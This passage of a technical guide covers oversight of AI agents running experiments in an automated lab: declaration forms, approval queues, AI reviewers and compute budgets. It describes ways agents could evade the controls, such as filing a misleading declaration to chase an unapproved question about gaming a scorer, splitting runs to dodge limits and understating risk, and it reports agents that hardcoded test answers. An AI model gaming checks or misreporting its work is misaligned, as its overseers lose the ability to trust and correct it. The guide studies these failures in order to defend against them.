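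Reviewing all 500 runs separately would take 125 hours. Approving the programme takes two hours, and reading five runs takes another hour and a quarter. The reviewers read two early runs to see whether the agent has understood the plan, and three late ones to look for drift. Launch software checks model size, listed datasets and processor time on every run, but it cannot detect whether the agent is still investigating the approved question. Because the reviewers read only five runs, they could easily miss a brief departure in the middle of the programme. The lab can accept that risk here because the models are small, the data are public, and it can delete a bad result before anyone outside the programme uses it.

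### Choosing the unit

A workable rule is to approve the largest unit whose limits software can enforce, provided the laboratory could undo the worst damage a single run might do. The fine-tuning programme passes both tests. Training a model to find weaknesses in software fails the second, because nobody can recall a leaked copy. A person should therefore approve each such experiment. Permissions alone are enough for routine work such as plotting existing results, as long as the agent cannot alter the originals or send anything out. Every other agent needs approved permissions as well as an approved programme or experiment. A person always makes the reserved decisions. Chemists who approve a campaign on laboratory instruments face the same choice, but they can undo fewer of their mistakes.

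Reviewers should decide for themselves whether to approve an experiment, a research programme or an agent's permissions. Researchers and agents both have a reason to describe their work as routine, because routine work passes review sooner.

Suppose that 40 of the example lab's 2,000 daily experiments need individual approval and the rest belong to four programmes of 490 each. Reviewing the individual experiments takes ten hours a day, the programmes eight and the agents' permissions two. The lab also faces four reserved decisions a week, and two reviewers each spend three hours preparing for each one, which adds about five hours a day. The total is 25 of the team's 30 hours, and the remaining five are enough to read 20 runs, or five from each programme. If the number of experiments needing individual approval rose from 40 to 60, or 3% of the daily experiments, the reviewers would have no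 time left to check the programmes they had already approved.

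## The declaration an agent files before launch

Once reviewers have approved a research programme, its agents can launch hundreds of experiments that nobody has reviewed individually. Before each launch, the agent should file a declaration, a structured form stating what it will run, why, what resources it will use and what result it expects. Launch software compares every declaration with the job it describes. People read the few that need individual approval, and look up others when something goes wrong.

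The form has to be short, and most of it has to be easy for software to process, because the example lab's reviewers don't have time to study 2,000 forms a day. Numbers and names chosen from a list are therefore more useful than paragraphs.

### The ten fields

| Field | What the agent states | Later decision it serves | What software can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The one thing the experiment should find out | Whether it belongs in the approved programme | Nothing: this rests on the agent's word |
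| Method | The steps, the main settings and the version of the code | Whether a reviewer should read the code | That the job runs this version, but not that the description fits it |
| Parent programme | The approval it runs under and the experiments it builds on | Which limits apply, and what to stop if an earlier result is wrong | That the approval is in force, and which earlier outputs the job loads |
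| Models and data | Everything the job reads or changes | Whether it needs new approval | All of it, from the files the job opens |
| Tools and network access | Each tool and each outside connection | Which permissions the job receives | All of it, if the job's environment blocks everything else |
| Compute | Expected and maximum processor-hours | Whether the budget covers it | The maximum, which the scheduler can enforce |
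| Expected result | A numerical range for one measurement | Whether the result needs a person's attention | That a range exists and, afterwards, whether the result fell inside it |
| Stopping conditions | Measurable signs that the run should end | When to stop without asking anyone | That software can measure them and act on them |
| Reversibility | What the run changes and how to undo it | Whether a person must approve it first | Where the job can write or send data, but not every consequence |
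| Responsible human | The person who answers for the run | Whom to call, and who may release a hold | That the name matches the approval, but not that the person understands the work |

Launch software should add the agent's identity, its model version and the time of filing, since it knows all three already.

The method should be precise enough for another agent to run the experiment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six AI models seven recent papers and had them register 415 small experiments on a fixed form with fields for the hypothesis, inputs, method, measurement, threshold and expected running time. Separate agents then implemented each experiment from its form and the original paper, and all but three produced a result.

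Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each model to forecast the results from the paper and the forms alone. These forecasts did not differ measurably in accuracy from those of the agents that had designed the experiments. A laboratory could therefore check an expected range by having a fresh copy read the declaration and predict the result. If the prediction is very different, the form may be missing something important. Kanke's forms were unusually complete, so the check may work less well on short ones.

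The agent should state its expected result as a range rather than a pass mark, because it can set a pass mark high or low. Four sets of agents in Kanke's study tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the pass mark at a difference of 5 percentage points and exceeded it, while the fourth set it at 8 and fell short. Yet the AI reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis.

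The range also has to allow for chance. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of model design conducted with AI agents, registered the prediction that one change would reduce a model's error by more than 0.002 bits per byte of text. The first comparison showed a reduction of 0.0040. The average reduction over three runs of each model, with different random starting points, was 0.0014, too small to distinguish from chance. An agent should therefore state how much the measurement varies between repeats of the same experiment.

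### Preregistration and other models for the form

Committing to a plan in advance is a practice from research on people. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, so that researchers cannot quietly choose whichever analysis gives the best result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts its history. In a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. Preregistration then spread through the social sciences, and preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, although careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

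Vaccaro proposes a template for studies in which people experiment on AI agents, covering the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding responses and the number of versions the researchers tried beforehand. The template wasn't designed for agents that run experiments, but one of the paper's arguments applies to them too. Horton and colleagues had objected that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to keep trying until something works. In a simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment, on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, the results ranged from a strong effect to none to a strong effect in the opposite direction. The example lab's agents could run that many versions in little more than a day and report only one.

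Scientists can preregister an experiment without anyone approving the plan. In a registered report, other scientists review the plan before the experiment. This practice is hard to find in AI, according to a column in the magazine of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. An automated laboratory needs both arrangements. An agent can start a run inside an approved programme once it has filed a declaration, but an experiment that needs individual approval has to wait for someone to read the plan.

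A declaration can be short when every run has the same limits. In *autoresearch*, a small public project that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, a person writes the instructions in one file and an agent edits another, which contains the model and its training code. Each run lasts five minutes and produces one score, which the agent uses to decide whether to keep its change. It can complete about 100 experiments overnight. Because the data, compute and measurement never change, a declaration would need to cover little beyond the edit and its expected effect. The published version only instructs the agent to leave the other files alone, so a laboratory would have to lock them.

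*The AutoResearch Moment* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the project to argue that people's main task is now to set the objective, the limits and the standard of evidence. It proposes that people publish these with the results, along with a record of the search and of who did what. Most of that belongs in the programme approval, which the declaration can refer to.

An agent should declare its settings even when software can already read them, as one *autoresearch* user's experience, published by O'Reilly, shows. A code-tidying program on the user's rented machine kept changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent had saved the file but before the run began. The agent checked only its saved versions, so it missed the change, and the user lost about four hours of computing. Comparing the declared setting with the one in the job would have exposed the problem immediately, though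 the mismatch would not have meant that the agent had lied.

*LoopTitan* comes closest to a complete system of declarations. Researchers wrote or approved a specification for each of its 12 studies, stating which models it compared, which settings had to stay fixed, what would count as an answer and how many processor-hours it could use. They also registered predictions in advance for 11 of them. For one study, they published the specification and four predictions at 10:28, and by 13:42 that day the project had launched eight runs and checked them against the specification. The runs used 315 of the 640 budgeted processor-hours. The checking software used each run's recorded settings, never an agent's report. But the project recorded only 482 runs in 36 days, or about 13 a day, and its specifications covered whole studies. At the example lab's volume, agents have to write most of the forms.

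There appears to be no published standard for such declarations. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, lists preregistering the main comparison among the steps that current systems most often omit. Some research groups have written forms for their own systems. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes one for brain-imaging analysis that records the question, permitted analyses, budgets, expected files and conditions for calling in a researcher. In the self-driving laboratory described in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves a card listing the objective, samples, method and maximum number of injections into the instrument, and software then checks every submission against it. A laboratory starting now will have to combine parts of forms like these.

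### A complete declaration

In the example lab's approved programme of 500 fine-tuning runs, an agent files this declaration for run 212:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is Model B more accurate if training leaves out the 20% of answers most likely to be wrong? |
| Method | Train Model B once on dataset 1 without those answers, test it on 2,000 questions held back from the dataset, and compare it with run 188, which used every answer. Code version 4f2a. |
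| Parent programme | Unreliable Answers, run 212 of 500; builds on run 188 |
| Models and data | Reads Model B (400 million parameters) and dataset 1; creates one new model |
| Tools and network access | Training software and the programme's job queue; no internet access |
| Compute | 1.5 processor-hours expected, 2 at most |
| Expected result | Accuracy of 71–75%, with 90% confidence. Run 188 scored 70%, and repeats vary by about 1 point. |
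| Stopping conditions | 2 processor-hours, or a training error above its starting value after 500 steps |
| Reversibility | Deleting the output folder removes everything the run creates |
| Responsible human | Ruth Maddox, the researcher named in the approval |

A person can read this in under a minute, and it is specific enough to disagree with. If the run scores 74%, nobody needs to review it, but a score of 93% would suggest that the training data included the held-back questions.

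### A misleading declaration

Later in the programme, the agent notices that the scoring program tends to accept long answers. It becomes interested in how far it can raise the score this way, which is a new question. It writes longer versions of the answers in dataset 1 and prepares to train the model from run 340 on them. Then it files this:

| Field | Entry | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Improve the robustness of Model B | Passes: software cannot tell that the question is new |
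| Method | Standard fine-tuning with minor adjustments. Code version 9c1d. | Passes: the job uses this version |
| Parent programme | Unreliable Answers, run 341 of 500 | Passes: the approval is in force |
| Models and data | Model B and dataset 1 | Fails: the job loads a different model and an unlisted file |
| Tools and network access | Standard tools | Fails: this names no tool on the list |
| Compute | 1.9 processor-hours | Passes: the limit is 2 |
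| Expected result | Improved performance | Fails: no measurement or range |
| Stopping conditions | When training is complete | Fails: nothing to measure |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Passes: the job can write to only one folder |
| Responsible human | Ruth Maddox | Passes: the name matches, although Maddox has not seen the run |

Three of the four failures are gaps in the form, so the software can return it to the agent to complete. The undeclared model and data are more serious because they fall outside the programme's terms, so the software puts the programme on hold.

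The agent could have pursued the same new question without breaking any limit. The approval allows it to vary the share of answers it ignores, so it could have kept the original dataset and ignored the shortest answers instead of the most doubtful ones. A declaration for that experiment would pass all ten checks if it gave a plausible range and a measurable stopping condition. To catch the change of question, a person or an AI reviewer would have to compare the stated question with the code that selects the answers.

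### How declarations go wrong

Agents fill in forms quickly and fluently, so boilerplate is the most likely failure. If all 2,000 declarations state "fully reversible", reviewers learn nothing from that field. A minimum length doesn't help, since an agent can easily pad an empty answer. It is better to copy the programme's standard entries automatically and have the agent state only how this run differs.

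Specific questions are harder to answer with boilerplate, and they can also change what agents propose. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent's early hypotheses were mostly small changes to settings. The researchers then required it to cite a paper for each hypothesis or declare the idea its own extrapolation, and the mix of proposals shifted noticeably. The form in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) requires the agent to explain how its plan differs from existing ones and which results would count against it.

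Agents may also tailor their forms to get them approved. If an agent's narrow ranges bring repeated inquiries, it has a reason to widen them. The laboratory can detect this by checking how often results fall inside the ranges. If an agent claims 90% confidence and all of its last 100 results fell inside, its ranges are too wide. Rejected forms are also worth keeping, because an agent that needed six attempts to get approval may have changed only the description, not the experiment.

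A limit on one kind of request can push agents towards another that is no better. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), a study of how agents choose measurements, originally capped repeat orders. In trial runs the agents complied by proposing new names, most of them non-viable, and the researchers withdrew the cap before the main run. Similarly, an agent can split a large experiment to stay below a compute threshold and still declare each part accurately. To total the parts, the software should identify related runs by the files they load, not by what the agent enters under "parent programme".

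Plans can also change after filing. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that agents may add experiments nobody requested, alter the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. A laboratory should therefore lock the declaration along with the code, and block the launch if either has changed. In *SlowLab* (2026), a test of agents on experiments they cannot undo, the run would not start unless the digital fingerprints of 167 files matched the locked versions. However, the lock left out the preregistration documents, whose fingerprints the researchers recorded afterwards.

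Early results in exploratory work often give a good reason to change the plan, so the declaration should not fix every detail. Vaccaro's template allows for changes through rules set in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. An agent can follow such a rule without filing again. For any other change, it should file a new version, and the laboratory should keep the old one.

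### Whether an untrusted agent should describe its own risk

One objection is that an agent planning something harmful will describe it as harmless, and a reassuring declaration may make a reviewer less careful than having none. Supporters of declarations reply that a false one is evidence, because software can record where the agent later contradicts it.

The best test of this reply only partly supports it. In *EPISTEME*, Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026) required coding agents to label each command with one of seven types, such as collecting information or making a lasting change, and to give a reason. Software then compared the label with what the command did to the files. The tasks had faulty tests that no honest solution could pass. Agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and in 44 of those they disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons. One agent wrote that it was replacing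 a formula with a table of expected answers to pass the tests.

The software found a false label in only three of the 49 runs, and in all three the agent had already disclosed the cheating in its reasons. Checking for contradictions therefore exposed no additional runs, and both methods missed five. This may be because agents often cheated through a file-editing tool that did not require them to choose a label, so the software had no label to check.

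The 44 disclosures are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The agents faced no consequences for being candid, and the people judging their reasons looked only at commands already known to be part of the cheating, which a reviewer would have to find among thousands of ordinary ones. The study also had no comparison group, so the agents might have been just as open in their usual logs.

The reply is therefore right about data, network access and compute, which a computer can observe, but weak about an agent's purpose. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, accepts that analysing an agent's code cannot completely rule out a hidden aim. It instead restricts what the agent can do and requires approval for actions with outside effects.

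A laboratory can still use the unverified fields if it lets them increase scrutiny but never reduce it. If an agent states that a run is irreversible, a person should review it. If the agent states that a run is harmless, the run should still get exactly the review that the verified fields call for. This rule gives agents a reason to understate risk, so someone else should assess it. In the laboratory described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), a separate safety agent that did not design the experiment has to approve it before it begins, though that agent can also be wrong.

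## Running the approval queue

After an agent declares an experiment, the experiment waits in the approval queue until the agent gets permission to start. Most of the example lab's 2,000 daily experiments should leave the queue within seconds, because they belong to approved programmes and software can check their limits. The few that need a person to decide are harder to handle, especially when no one is free.

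### From filing to launch

A declaration goes through up to six steps:

1. Launch software compares it with the job and with the approval it cites. The software returns an incomplete form to the agent, and puts the programme on hold if the job breaks its terms.
2. An AI reviewer, a model that assesses a proposed experiment before it runs, reads the declaration and the code. It looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as a new question pursued with approved data.
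3. A run inside an approved programme starts if neither check found a problem. Everything else goes to a person, including every experiment that needs individual approval, however low the AI reviewer rates its risk.
4. The human reviewer approves the experiment, approves it with tighter limits, sends it back with a question or refuses it, and gives a reason.
5. If nobody has decided within a set time, say two hours, the case goes to a second named person.
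6. If that person doesn't answer either, a default rule applies.

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes a similar design for agents in regulated businesses, which checks each action before, during and after it happens and sends some cases to a person. Besanson tested it on a simulated purchasing task, repeated 50 times. No action broke a strict rule as long as the software could recognise violations exactly. When Besanson made the checks less reliable, violations got through in proportion to the checks' errors. The rules people write for the first step in the queue therefore limit how well that step works.

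### When nobody answers

Launch by default keeps research moving, but it weakens review when reviewers are busiest. If the example lab's reviewers can decide 120 cases a day and 130 arrive, ten experiments a day will start without review. These may well include the hardest cases, since reviewers short of time tend to leave those until last.

Refusal by default avoids this but causes delays. It also creates work, because agents usually refile expired requests. The lab should record these requests as expired, so that nobody later mistakes them for ones that a reviewer read and rejected.

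Besanson makes the default depend on how long an action remains reversible. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than that, the system refuses the action. Suppose a small training run writes to a single folder, and other experiments will start using its output in three hours. If the wait is nine minutes, the lab can start the run and delete the output if the reviewer objects, but after five hours other experiments would already be using it. The lab can also extend the time available by locking the folder until someone has reviewed the run, so that it risks only the processor time.

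None of this helps with experiments that nobody can undo, such as training a model to find weaknesses in software. The queue should refuse runs by default, except for small ones with locked output, which it can launch by default.

### How long referrals wait

A referral is a case that the software or the AI reviewer sends to a person. How long it waits depends mainly on the load, the share of the reviewers' capacity that referrals use up:

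*ρ* = *λ* / (*cμ*)

Here *ρ* is the load, *λ* is the number of referrals arriving per hour, *c* is the number of reviewers and *μ* is the number of reviews each one completes per hour. The example lab has six reviewers who each complete four reviews an hour, so *cμ* is 24. If 100 referrals arrive during the day's five hours of review time, *λ* is 20 and the load is 20/24, or 83%.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, gives the probability *P* that a referral finds all the reviewers busy. For six reviewers it is:

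*P* = *B* / (*A* + *B*)

*A* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + *a*³/3! + *a*⁴/4! + *a*⁵/5!

*B* = (*a*⁶/6!) / (1 − *ρ*)

The symbol *a* is *λ*/*μ*, the average number of reviewers that the referrals keep busy. *A* covers the cases when at least one reviewer is free, and *B* covers the cases when all are busy. An exclamation mark after a number means multiplying it by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The average wait in hours is *P*/(*cμ* − *λ*).

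At 100 referrals a day, *a* is 5, *A* is 91.4 and *B* is 130.2. *P* is then 0.59, and the average wait is 0.59/4 of an hour, or about nine minutes. The formula gives these results for other volumes:

| Referrals a day | Load | Chance of having to wait | Average wait, in review time | Share waiting over two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 10% | 30 seconds | Almost none |
| 100 | 83% | 59% | 9 minutes | 1 in 5,000 |
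| 110 | 92% | 78% | 23 minutes | 1.4% |
| 115 | 96% | 89% | 53 minutes | 12% |
| 119 | 99% | 98% | 4.9 hours | 65% |
| More than 120 | Over 100% | Nearly all | Grows without end | Nearly all, eventually |

The reviewers have five hours a day, so a 4.9-hour wait is nearly a full working day. The wait rises so steeply because reviewers can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one. Only spare capacity can clear the backlog, and at 119 referrals a day the team can catch up by only one case a day.

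The formula assumes that referrals arrive at random and join one shared line, that review times vary widely, and that every case stays in line until someone answers it. It gives long-run averages, and a queue that started empty would take months to reach the figure for 119. However, agents often file in batches. Forty referrals that arrive together will occupy all six reviewers for an hour and 40 minutes even if nothing else comes in, so real waits will often be longer than the table shows.

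A load of 83% leaves a sixth of the lab's review capacity spare, and the lab may need all of it. If one reviewer falls ill, capacity drops to 100 reviews and the queue has no slack. The same happens if the average review takes 18 minutes instead of 15. Returned cases can also use up the slack. If reviewers send back a share *r* of the cases they read and the agents refile all of them, 100 new referrals become 100/(1 − *r*) reviews, or 120 when *r* is one in six.

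The division of work proposed earlier for the example lab leaves about the right margin. Approvals and reserved decisions took 25 of the team's 30 hours, the equivalent of 100 short reviews. The team spent the other five hours reading runs from approved programmes, which it can put off on a bad day because no agent is waiting for it. But if the team puts this reading off every day, nobody is checking the programmes.

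Waits are also much shorter when reviewers share one queue. If the lab gave each reviewer a separate queue, the average wait at 100 referrals a day would be 75 minutes instead of nine, because one reviewer could be idle while another had five cases waiting. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of human review centres, likewise uses a single queue served by several experts. However, a shared queue sends related experiments to different reviewers. The lab could use it for most referrals and assign fixed reviewers only to programmes whose experiments could be dangerous in combination.

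AI assistance can lengthen the queue even when it saves reviewers time. *Queue & AI* (2026) demonstrates this with a standard result for a single reviewer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

average wait = *λ* × *E*[*S*²] / (2(1 − *ρ*))

*E*[*S*²] is the average of the squared review times, so a few very long reviews raise it sharply. If a referral arrives every 20 minutes on average and each review takes exactly 15 minutes, the average wait is 22.5 minutes. Suppose AI summaries then cut nine in ten reviews to five minutes, but the tenth takes 90 because its summary was misleading and the reviewer has to start again. The average wait rises to 64 minutes, even though the average review time falls to 13.5 minutes.

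*Queue & AI* also finds that careful checking causes more delay when the queue is congested, because each extra minute on one case holds up all the others. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners who had less time for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An overloaded laboratory may therefore have no backlog, because its reviewers have started approving requests faster.

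### Slowing agents when reviewers fall behind

A laboratory can decide in advance how much work is too much. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report written for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time. They also list measurements that show whether people are coping. They leave the limits to each organisation, so the warning levels here are only suggestions for the example lab:

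| Measurement | Meaning | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Load per reviewer | Reviews assigned to one person | More than 17 a day, out of a possible 20 |
| Queue age | How long the oldest undecided case has waited | Two hours of review time |
| Dwell time | How long a reviewer keeps a case open | A median below ten minutes |
| Override rate | How often a reviewer departs from the recommended decision | Half its usual level |

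Dwell time may fall because the cases have become easier, and the override rate may fall because the AI reviewer has improved. But if both fall while the queue is growing, hurried approval is the more likely explanation. Reid and colleagues also track how many planted faults reviewers catch, which tests attention more directly.

Reid and colleagues say that when load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the low-priority ones or add reviewers. Hiring takes weeks, so in practice a laboratory has to start by slowing or pausing agents. At 115 referrals a day, pausing the agents responsible for 15 of them would eventually cut the average wait from 53 minutes to nine. The paused agents could continue with work that already has approval.

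Launch software should apply the limit automatically, because the people who want results soonest will always have a reason to delay slowing down. Raising the limit weakens oversight of agents, so it should be a reserved decision. Reid and colleagues point out that reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its unfinished work. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse new requests can do little about an experiment that has already started.

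### Limiting what enters review

Pausing agents deals with an overload that has already begun. Naito wants institutions to limit what enters review in the first place. *Flow-by-Flow* is about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit and AI has made submitting cheap. Naito defines the load as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If it grows by a share *g* each period while capacity stays fixed, reviewers run out of time after *t* periods:

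*t* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

The symbol *s* is capacity divided by the starting load, and ln is the natural logarithm. The example lab has an *s* of 1.2 when 100 referrals arrive a day. If referrals grow by 10% a month, the lab reaches capacity in just under two months. Doubling the number of reviewers would add about seven months.

Naito concludes that slowing growth is better than adding capacity, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload. This holds for an institution with plenty of spare capacity. For a laboratory already close to its limit, doubling the staff would gain much more time than halving growth to 5% a month, which would extend the time only from 1.9 months to 3.7. Both measures only delay the overload, whereas a firm cap on new referrals prevents it.

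The *Flow-by-Flow* design has two main parts. The first limits reviewers' total time, such as to 100 hours a week, and carries over unfinished work. This protects the quality of each review, but the queue still grows without end if too much comes in. The second scores how much work a submission will cause, using things that software can count, which for a laboratory might be the numbers of runs, datasets and tools. The software divides each count by its usual value, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. With equal weights, a proposal with twice the usual number of all three would score 8. Submissions with high scores, and those beyond a person's allowance, require a verified person to spend time waiting. Naito rules out charging money instead because rich submitters would hardly notice it.

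In simulations, the design delayed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. That result depends on assumed growth rates, and in most of the simulated cases the advantage disappeared if the effect on load faded within about six years. People also adapt to such scores. After the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Agents could similarly pack several experiments into one declaration, so a laboratory should measure the time reviewers spend as well as the number of forms.

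An automated laboratory has an easier problem than a patent office because it can tell its agents to propose less. It could give each responsible researcher a daily allowance. With 25 researchers and 100 referrals a day, each researcher could put forward four and would have to choose among the agents' proposals. The agents' own rankings are of limited help in choosing. Kanke found that agents' top choices matched the experiment AI judges valued most more often than a random pick did, but did not show that they did better than taking whichever experiment the agent wrote first.

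A strict allowance may also crowd out unusual work. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warns that every project can look plausible on its own while all rest on the same mistaken assumption. The paper recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn such an assumption. The example lab might keep ten of its 100 places for these experiments.

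### What an AI reviewer can judge

An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 declarations, which is one reason to let it decide most of them. The available evidence mostly concerns the scientific quality of proposals rather than their risk, but it gives some idea of how well models judge a plan before anyone carries it out.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models to tell sound research proposals from unsound ones and compared their answers with experts' judgements. With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it recognised to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%.

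Either prompt would cause trouble at the example lab. If 20 of its 2,000 daily proposals are unsound, a reviewer with the ordinary prompt would catch about one. With the aggressive prompt, it would catch 11 but also flag about 507 sound proposals, and those 518 referrals would be more than four times what the human reviewers can handle. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory should measure both kinds of error before it connects an AI reviewer to the queue.

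*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well newer models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal that the researcher preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best.

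Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. An AI reviewer in an approval queue might similarly favour an experiment because it suits the programme's question, and pay too little attention to what else the experiment could do. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, but did not consistently help the other models.

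People were unreliable too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among confident judgements. This supports having two reviewers discuss difficult cases before deciding, even though it takes twice the time. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism of the test, but reviewers at the example lab have only 15 minutes.

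Models do far better when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems, which a separate coding agent then ran. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, needing less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

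These problems were deliberately easy to score, and a model could try an idea, see the result and adjust. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

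A reviewer deciding whether a dangerous experiment may start has to judge a written plan and gets no score to learn from, so the task is closer to the one in *TASTE* than to the one in *TasteVal*. Asking several models helps only partly because, as DeBardeleben notes, their agreement doesn't prove an idea is sound if they share training data and ways of failing.

AI companies already offer automatic approval for much smaller decisions. Auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and auto-review in OpenAI's Codex use a model to answer permission requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as whether an agent may run a particular command. Anthropic warns that auto mode reduces risk but does not remove it, and may allow some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. OpenAI's auto-review leaves the limits of the agent's restricted environment in place. Both features judge single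 actions, so neither is a substitute for reviewing a research programme.

An AI reviewer is most useful when it answers a narrow question and a person can check the answer. *TasteVal* used one this way, to read every proposed experiment before the coding agent saw it and enforce the rules of the test. At the example lab, the AI reviewer could compare the stated question with the code that selects the training data and quote any lines that don't match. A human reviewer can confirm the mismatch in a minute or two. If the AI reviewer reports only that an experiment "looks safe", the human reviewer has nothing to check and must either trust the report or redo the review.

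## Limiting the compute that agents can spend

A compute budget sets how much processor time or money an agent, a group of agents or a research programme may use before someone has to approve more. It limits the damage when an AI reviewer misjudges a plan or a busy person approves one without reading it properly.

### Why compute is a good place to set limits

On a shared cluster, every computational experiment gets its processors from a scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run and when. The scheduler can block a job without information about its purpose. It also measures what each job uses, so the laboratory doesn't have to rely on an agent's own report. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most AI models.

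Compute also limits how much agents can achieve. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than AI companies make today.

Usually, though, a limit will stop an ordinary mistake. Purdue RCAC, a university computing centre, warns that an agent stuck resubmitting a failing GPU job can use up an allocation within hours. NERSC, a US national computing centre, similarly warns that wrong commands can waste allocated time or launch unintended jobs.

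The main weakness of compute limits is that experiments that use little compute can still be dangerous. Fine-tuning a small model on material about weapons might take two GPU-hours, which any reasonable limit would allow. Preventing it requires restricting data or having a person read the plan. The scheduler also can't count computing that an agent obtains outside the cluster, which is one reason to restrict network access. Limits set in GPU-hours loosen as hardware improves. If a laboratory replaces its chips with ones twice as fast, agents can do twice as much computation within the same limit.

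### Kinds of limit and where to enforce them

Suppose the example lab has 1,000 GPUs, or 24,000 GPU-hours a day. It might set five limits:

| Limit | Setting | Where the lab enforces it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per experiment | 50 GPU-hours | The scheduler, which ends a job that reaches the limit | Many small runs |
| Per agent | 200 GPU-hours a day | The account system, which links each job to an agent | Several agents sharing the work |
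| Per programme | 5,000 GPU-hours in total | The launch software, which keeps one account for all the programme's runs | Work spread over several programmes |
| Per day | 15,000 GPU-hours for all agents | The scheduler | Slow work that goes on for weeks |
| Agents at once | 300 | The service that starts agents | A few agents with large jobs |

Individual approvals can set lower limits, as the one for 500 fine-tuning runs did.

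The limit per agent is the hardest to define. Under Purdue RCAC's instructions for agents, each agent acts as a user and has exactly that user's privileges. An allowance tied to the user therefore covers all of that user's agents together. This is simple, but one faulty agent can use up the compute that the others need. Giving each agent a separate allowance avoids this problem, provided that an agent that starts another has to share its own allowance with it. Otherwise, an agent could double its allowance by starting a copy of itself.

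The limit on the number of agents covers compute that the cluster's scheduler may never track. Agents use compute when they reason as well as when they run experiments, and the models behind them often run on another company's machines. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* gives an agent a two-hour job with four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and advises users to request a GPU only when the agent will run code that needs one. A laboratory that follows this advice still needs a separate budget, usually in money, for the model's reasoning.

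### How a shared budget catches split work

Suppose agents at the example lab launch 20 runs a day for 20 days, and each run uses all 50 GPU-hours that the cap allows per run. Together, the 400 runs use 20,000 GPU-hours. If each run continues training the model that the previous run saved, they amount to a single large training run, which a person should have approved as a reserved decision.

Most of the lab's limits would not stop this. Five agents sharing the work would each use 200 GPU-hours a day, exactly their allowance. Their daily total of 1,000 is far below 15,000, and their 20 runs a day are only 1% of the lab's experiments. Only the programme budget stops them. After 100 runs, on the fifth day, the programme has used its 5,000 GPU-hours and the launch software blocks the next run.

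This works only if the software reserves compute before a run starts. It should accept a new run when

*U* + *R* + *m* ≤ *B*

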